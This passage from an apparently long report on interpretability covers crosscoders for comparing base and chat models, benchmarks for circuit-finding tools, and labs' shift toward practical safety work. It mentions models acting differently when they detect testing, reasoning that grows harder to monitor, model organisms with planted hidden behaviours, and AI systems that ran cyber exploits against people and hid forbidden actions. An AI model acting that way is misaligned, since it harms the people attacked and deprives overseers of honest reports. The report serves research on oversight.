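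None of these studies derives rules from a model's features or weights and uses them to predict which untested combinations will succeed. A team could try this first on networks like those of Ramesh and colleagues, which are small enough to test on all 4 million combinations, and count how many the rules predicted correctly.

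## What can an incomplete catalogue of skills be used for?

An incomplete list of a model's skills can be enough for a developer to find out what changed between two versions of the model, or whether it has a particular skill that worries them. Researchers have tried to answer both kinds of question with partial lists, and have built benchmarks to check whether their tools find what is really there. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to describe whole models.

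### One dictionary for two models

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot with a shorter second round of training, called fine-tuning. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect fine-tuning to have limited effects because it takes far less computation than the original training. Listing what fine-tuning changes might therefore be feasible even if listing everything the model can do isn't.

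They looked for the changes with a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength fᵢ for each feature. Each feature has two directions, pᵢ for the base model and qᵢ for the chat model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild both activations:

base: x̂ = b + f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₘpₘ

chat: ŷ = c + f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₘqₘ

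If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base direction to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

score = ½(1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖))

A feature whose base and chat directions are equally long scores 0.5, and one with no base direction scores 1. Minder and colleagues call features above 0.9 *chat-only*. When Anthropic's researchers introduced this method in 2024, they found such features and suggested that fine-tuning had created them.

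### Features that only looked new

Minder and colleagues found that many chat-only features were in the base model after all. The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty much like that of a basic SAE:

penalty = λ × Σᵢ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

This can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's, and λ is 1. The penalty shortens each contribution by λ/2 = 0.5 and sets anything smaller to zero. This leaves a contribution of 0.5 for the chat model and none for the base model, so the feature gets a score of 1 even though the base model also represents the concept. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

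The other problem, *latent decoupling*, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with two separate ones:

| Representation of the concept | Penalty, with λ = 1 | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| One base-only and one chat-only feature | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues did find pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

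To detect both problems, they find the number β that scales a feature's chat contribution to best fit the base model's activations. They then do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder's contribution has length 0.5, so the best β is 0.8 for the base model and 2 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.4, which correctly shows that the concept is two fifths as strong in the base model. A feature that fine-tuning really added should have a ratio near zero.

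They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed this check. They repaired the crosscoder by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features across each batch of text. A shared feature then takes up one of the limited places, while two separate features would take up two, and nothing pushes the shared feature's base direction to zero. Most of the chat-only features in the repaired crosscoder passed the check. The original design had similar problems with models from the Llama 3 family and with models that had learned reasoning or medical knowledge through further training.

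### New skills or new manners?

The repaired crosscoder found features that are easy to interpret. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes and is strongly active on "I really don't like french people!" but inactive on "How to build a bomb?" Others are active when the user states something false, asks for a summary or wants a reply of a certain length. A feature for questions about personal experience had an activation strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?"

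These are mostly situations in which a chatbot should respond in a particular way. None of them shows that fine-tuning taught Gemma a new skill. For instance, the base model may already have been able to recognise false claims, and fine-tuning may only have taught it to react to them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

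Their test of the features' effects is also consistent with a change of manner. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the crosscoder's features, and measured the remaining KL divergence from the real chat model's output. Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78% over tokens 2 to 10 of the reply, but by only 59% over the whole reply. Of the 3,176 features with the highest scores, the top half alone reduced it by 50% on the early tokens, and the bottom half by 6%. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than its features did. The opening words often determine whether the model refuses and what tone it takes, while most of a calculation or a program comes later, where the dictionary misses more.

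About 40% of the chat-only features were active mostly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Using the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as or slightly better than adding the top half of the features. A lot of what makes the model a chatbot therefore seems to be information stored at the point where it is about to answer.

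A new skill might not produce a new feature. The backtracking vector described earlier was present in both a base model and the reasoning model made from it, but triggered backtracking only in the reasoning model. A crosscoder could reasonably list that direction as shared, and a researcher looking only at the differences would miss the skill. The models that Yuan and colleagues trained on string functions would make a good test, because all of them had learned the same functions but only some had practised combining them. If a crosscoder found no difference between the two groups, that would count strongly against using it to detect new skills.

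Crosscoders are getting better at finding narrow changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features that the two models don't share and directs the differences between their activations to that part. The researchers tested it on ten *model organisms*, models deliberately given an unusual behaviour so that researchers know what a tool should find. A design succeeded if it found a feature whose top-activating texts matched the behaviour and which changed the model's output when the researchers steered with it. The new design succeeded on all ten and an older one on six. The repaired kind of crosscoder succeeded on five with 200 active features and on four with 400.

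This is an improvement because the researchers knew the right answers. But the behaviours included hinting at a secret word, holding a false belief about abortion in Kansas, and behaving in broadly harmful ways after narrow training. Of these, only the hinting is much like a skill, and finding the feature for the secret word doesn't explain how the model composes its hints.

Developers may also want to compare their model with a competitor's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for models with different designs, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Its crosscoders train on 100 million pairs of activations, with both activations in a pair taken from the same point in the text. Half of the text is from web pages and half is from chatbot conversations. As with random samples of attribution graphs, a skill rarely needed for such text could be missing from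 the comparison.

### Looking for one skill

A team that already suspects a skill can choose prompts that need it. Suppose a security team wants to know whether a model can join partial exploits into a complete attack. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer requires joining the parts.
2. Trace some successes and some failures, and look for an intermediate result, such as a representation of what the first exploit has made possible.
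3. Replace that result with the one from another prompt, and predict how the rest of the attack should change.
4. Repeat the replacement on prompts they didn't use in the tracing, with random features for comparison.

Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning followed much the same steps, as did the experiment that replaced Texas with California in Haiku. No study in this report has followed them for exploit writing, where the answer is thousands of tokens long.

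Behavioural testing is an alternative that usually takes less work. If the model writes a working attack, the team knows it can do so without examining its internals. Failures are harder to interpret. After 300 independent failures in a row, the team can be about 95% confident that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, by the same calculation as for sampling graphs. But that calculation covers only the kind of prompt the team tested, and a model that succeeds on one prompt in 200 would still be dangerous if an attacker could try thousands of times.

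An intervention can help distinguish a model that can't do something from one that merely doesn't. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for a planned noun, the models became much more likely to write "an" where they had been wrong before. A behavioural test would have scored those cases as failures, although the later steps of the procedure were in place. But the researchers supplied part of the answer by strengthening the features for the right noun. Similarly, if a security team adds a vector that contains the missing step of an attack, a successful attack doesn't show that the model could have found the step itself. A function vector for antonyms is better evidence in this respect, because it works for "hot" and "up" without containing "cold" or "down".

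Failing to find a skill in a feature dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the mechanism could lie in the error terms or in features the dictionary never learned. A targeted search is therefore better at confirming that a model has a suspected skill than at ruling it out.

Sometimes researchers don't need a catalogue, only one reliable direction that they can change inside the model before running the behavioural tests again. This can help when a model detects that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding a vector to the activations worked better than complex methods.

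### Do the tools find what is there?

All of these uses depend on tools that could be wrong. The strictest check is to run a tool on a network with a built-in procedure and see how much of that procedure it recovers. On small networks, tools have recovered anywhere from everything to almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition recovered all 40 features that a network had stored in 10 dimensions. In Lange and colleagues' hand-built network, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced every output, but none of its features represented the second of the procedure's two steps.

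Nobody can calculate such a share for an ordinary language model, since its full procedures are unknown, so researchers sometimes use a well-studied circuit instead. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tests whether cross-layer transcoders can recover how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Using a known circuit is easier than building a procedure into a model, but the circuit is itself an interpretation, so the check is only as reliable as the earlier research.

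Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, set up a standard comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks and five models. One part tests methods for finding circuits. A common way to define a circuit's *faithfulness* is:

faithfulness = (circuit's performance − baseline) / (whole model's performance − baseline)

The baseline is the performance with every component removed. If the whole model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit scores it 3 points above, and the baseline is 0, then the faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a method does well if even its small circuits work. The best methods either estimated how much each connection affects the output or trained a mask that keeps only the connections needed for the task.

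The other part of the benchmark more closely resembles replacing Texas with California. The researchers name a variable that the model should need for a task and use each method to locate where the activations represent it. They then change the variable there and check whether the answer changes as predicted. SAE features did no better than the plain entries of the activation vector. The best method was *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a set of directions that produces the predicted change when researchers swap the activations along those directions between two prompts.

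This result is a serious argument against using dictionaries when a team already has a step in mind. But distributed alignment search needs someone to name the variable first, so it can't find a step that nobody has thought of. The benchmark doesn't score SAEs on finding such steps, although that is the main reason to want a catalogue.

A competition later that year improved on the first results, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Combining several methods helped to find circuits, as did discarding components whose effect on the output was unstable. Methods that used nonlinear functions or small networks were substantially better at locating variables. A more flexible method may find variables that simpler ones miss, but it can also more easily compute the variable itself, so researchers need to test it on prompts that weren't used to train it.

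Neither score measures how much of a procedure a tool has recovered. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one tiny network that all performed perfectly.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence to go well. The team now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which researchers can score today and which resemble a real safety problem. One such task might be to stop a model from recognising when it is being tested. If a simple vector does this better than a dictionary, the team uses the vector. Nanda, who leads the team, argues for judging research by such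 tasks instead of by how completely it explains a model.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim was once to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

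One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to monitor activations directly. The change also affects any catalogue of skills, because a model may no longer need to write down its intermediate steps.

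Another use is investigating incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it. Existing tools suit this work fairly well because an investigator starts with one known event and can choose which tokens to trace.

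At least some Anthropic researchers still hope to read a neural network like a computer program. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described this as an ambition of the field, though its results showed how difficult it is even for a network with one layer.

### The case for continuing

Critics of the practical approach doubt that researchers can pursue both understanding and good scores. Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers will favor the score whenever the two conflict. One example is a tool that describes a model's activations in words. It may be useful for monitoring, but researchers can't trace which part of the activation led to the description, and the description can include thoughts the model never had.

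A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to asking how research will be useful before doing it, arguing that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. This is a fair reason not to plan everything around the next few years, but we can't use it to choose which ambitious project to fund, since many projects with no clear use never find one.

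The choice between the two approaches is less stark for a catalogue of skills. Researchers could secretly teach a model a skill and ask another team to find it without telling them what to look for. This proxy task would have a clear score, and no team could do well on it just by testing for skills it already suspects. The model organisms in *Delta-Crosscoder* are close to this setup, although that method also uses the model from before the change.

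*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which builds on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, gives the most concrete plan for full understanding. It reports that the circuits in these models are often simple enough to understand fully in a day. To test a circuit, the researchers replace every activation outside it with that activation's average over all the training text. Averaging over only the task's own prompts would make the test easier to pass, because the average activation on a set of sums still contains the information that the text is a sum. With averages over all text, the circuit itself has to compute that information.

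The author admits that even this test is weaker than the strictest ones, and that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The next step would be to develop good measures of interpretability and improve models' scores on them, with an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, as a possible goal. Cammarata is more optimistic and thinks researchers can already understand most neurons in far larger models as they are.
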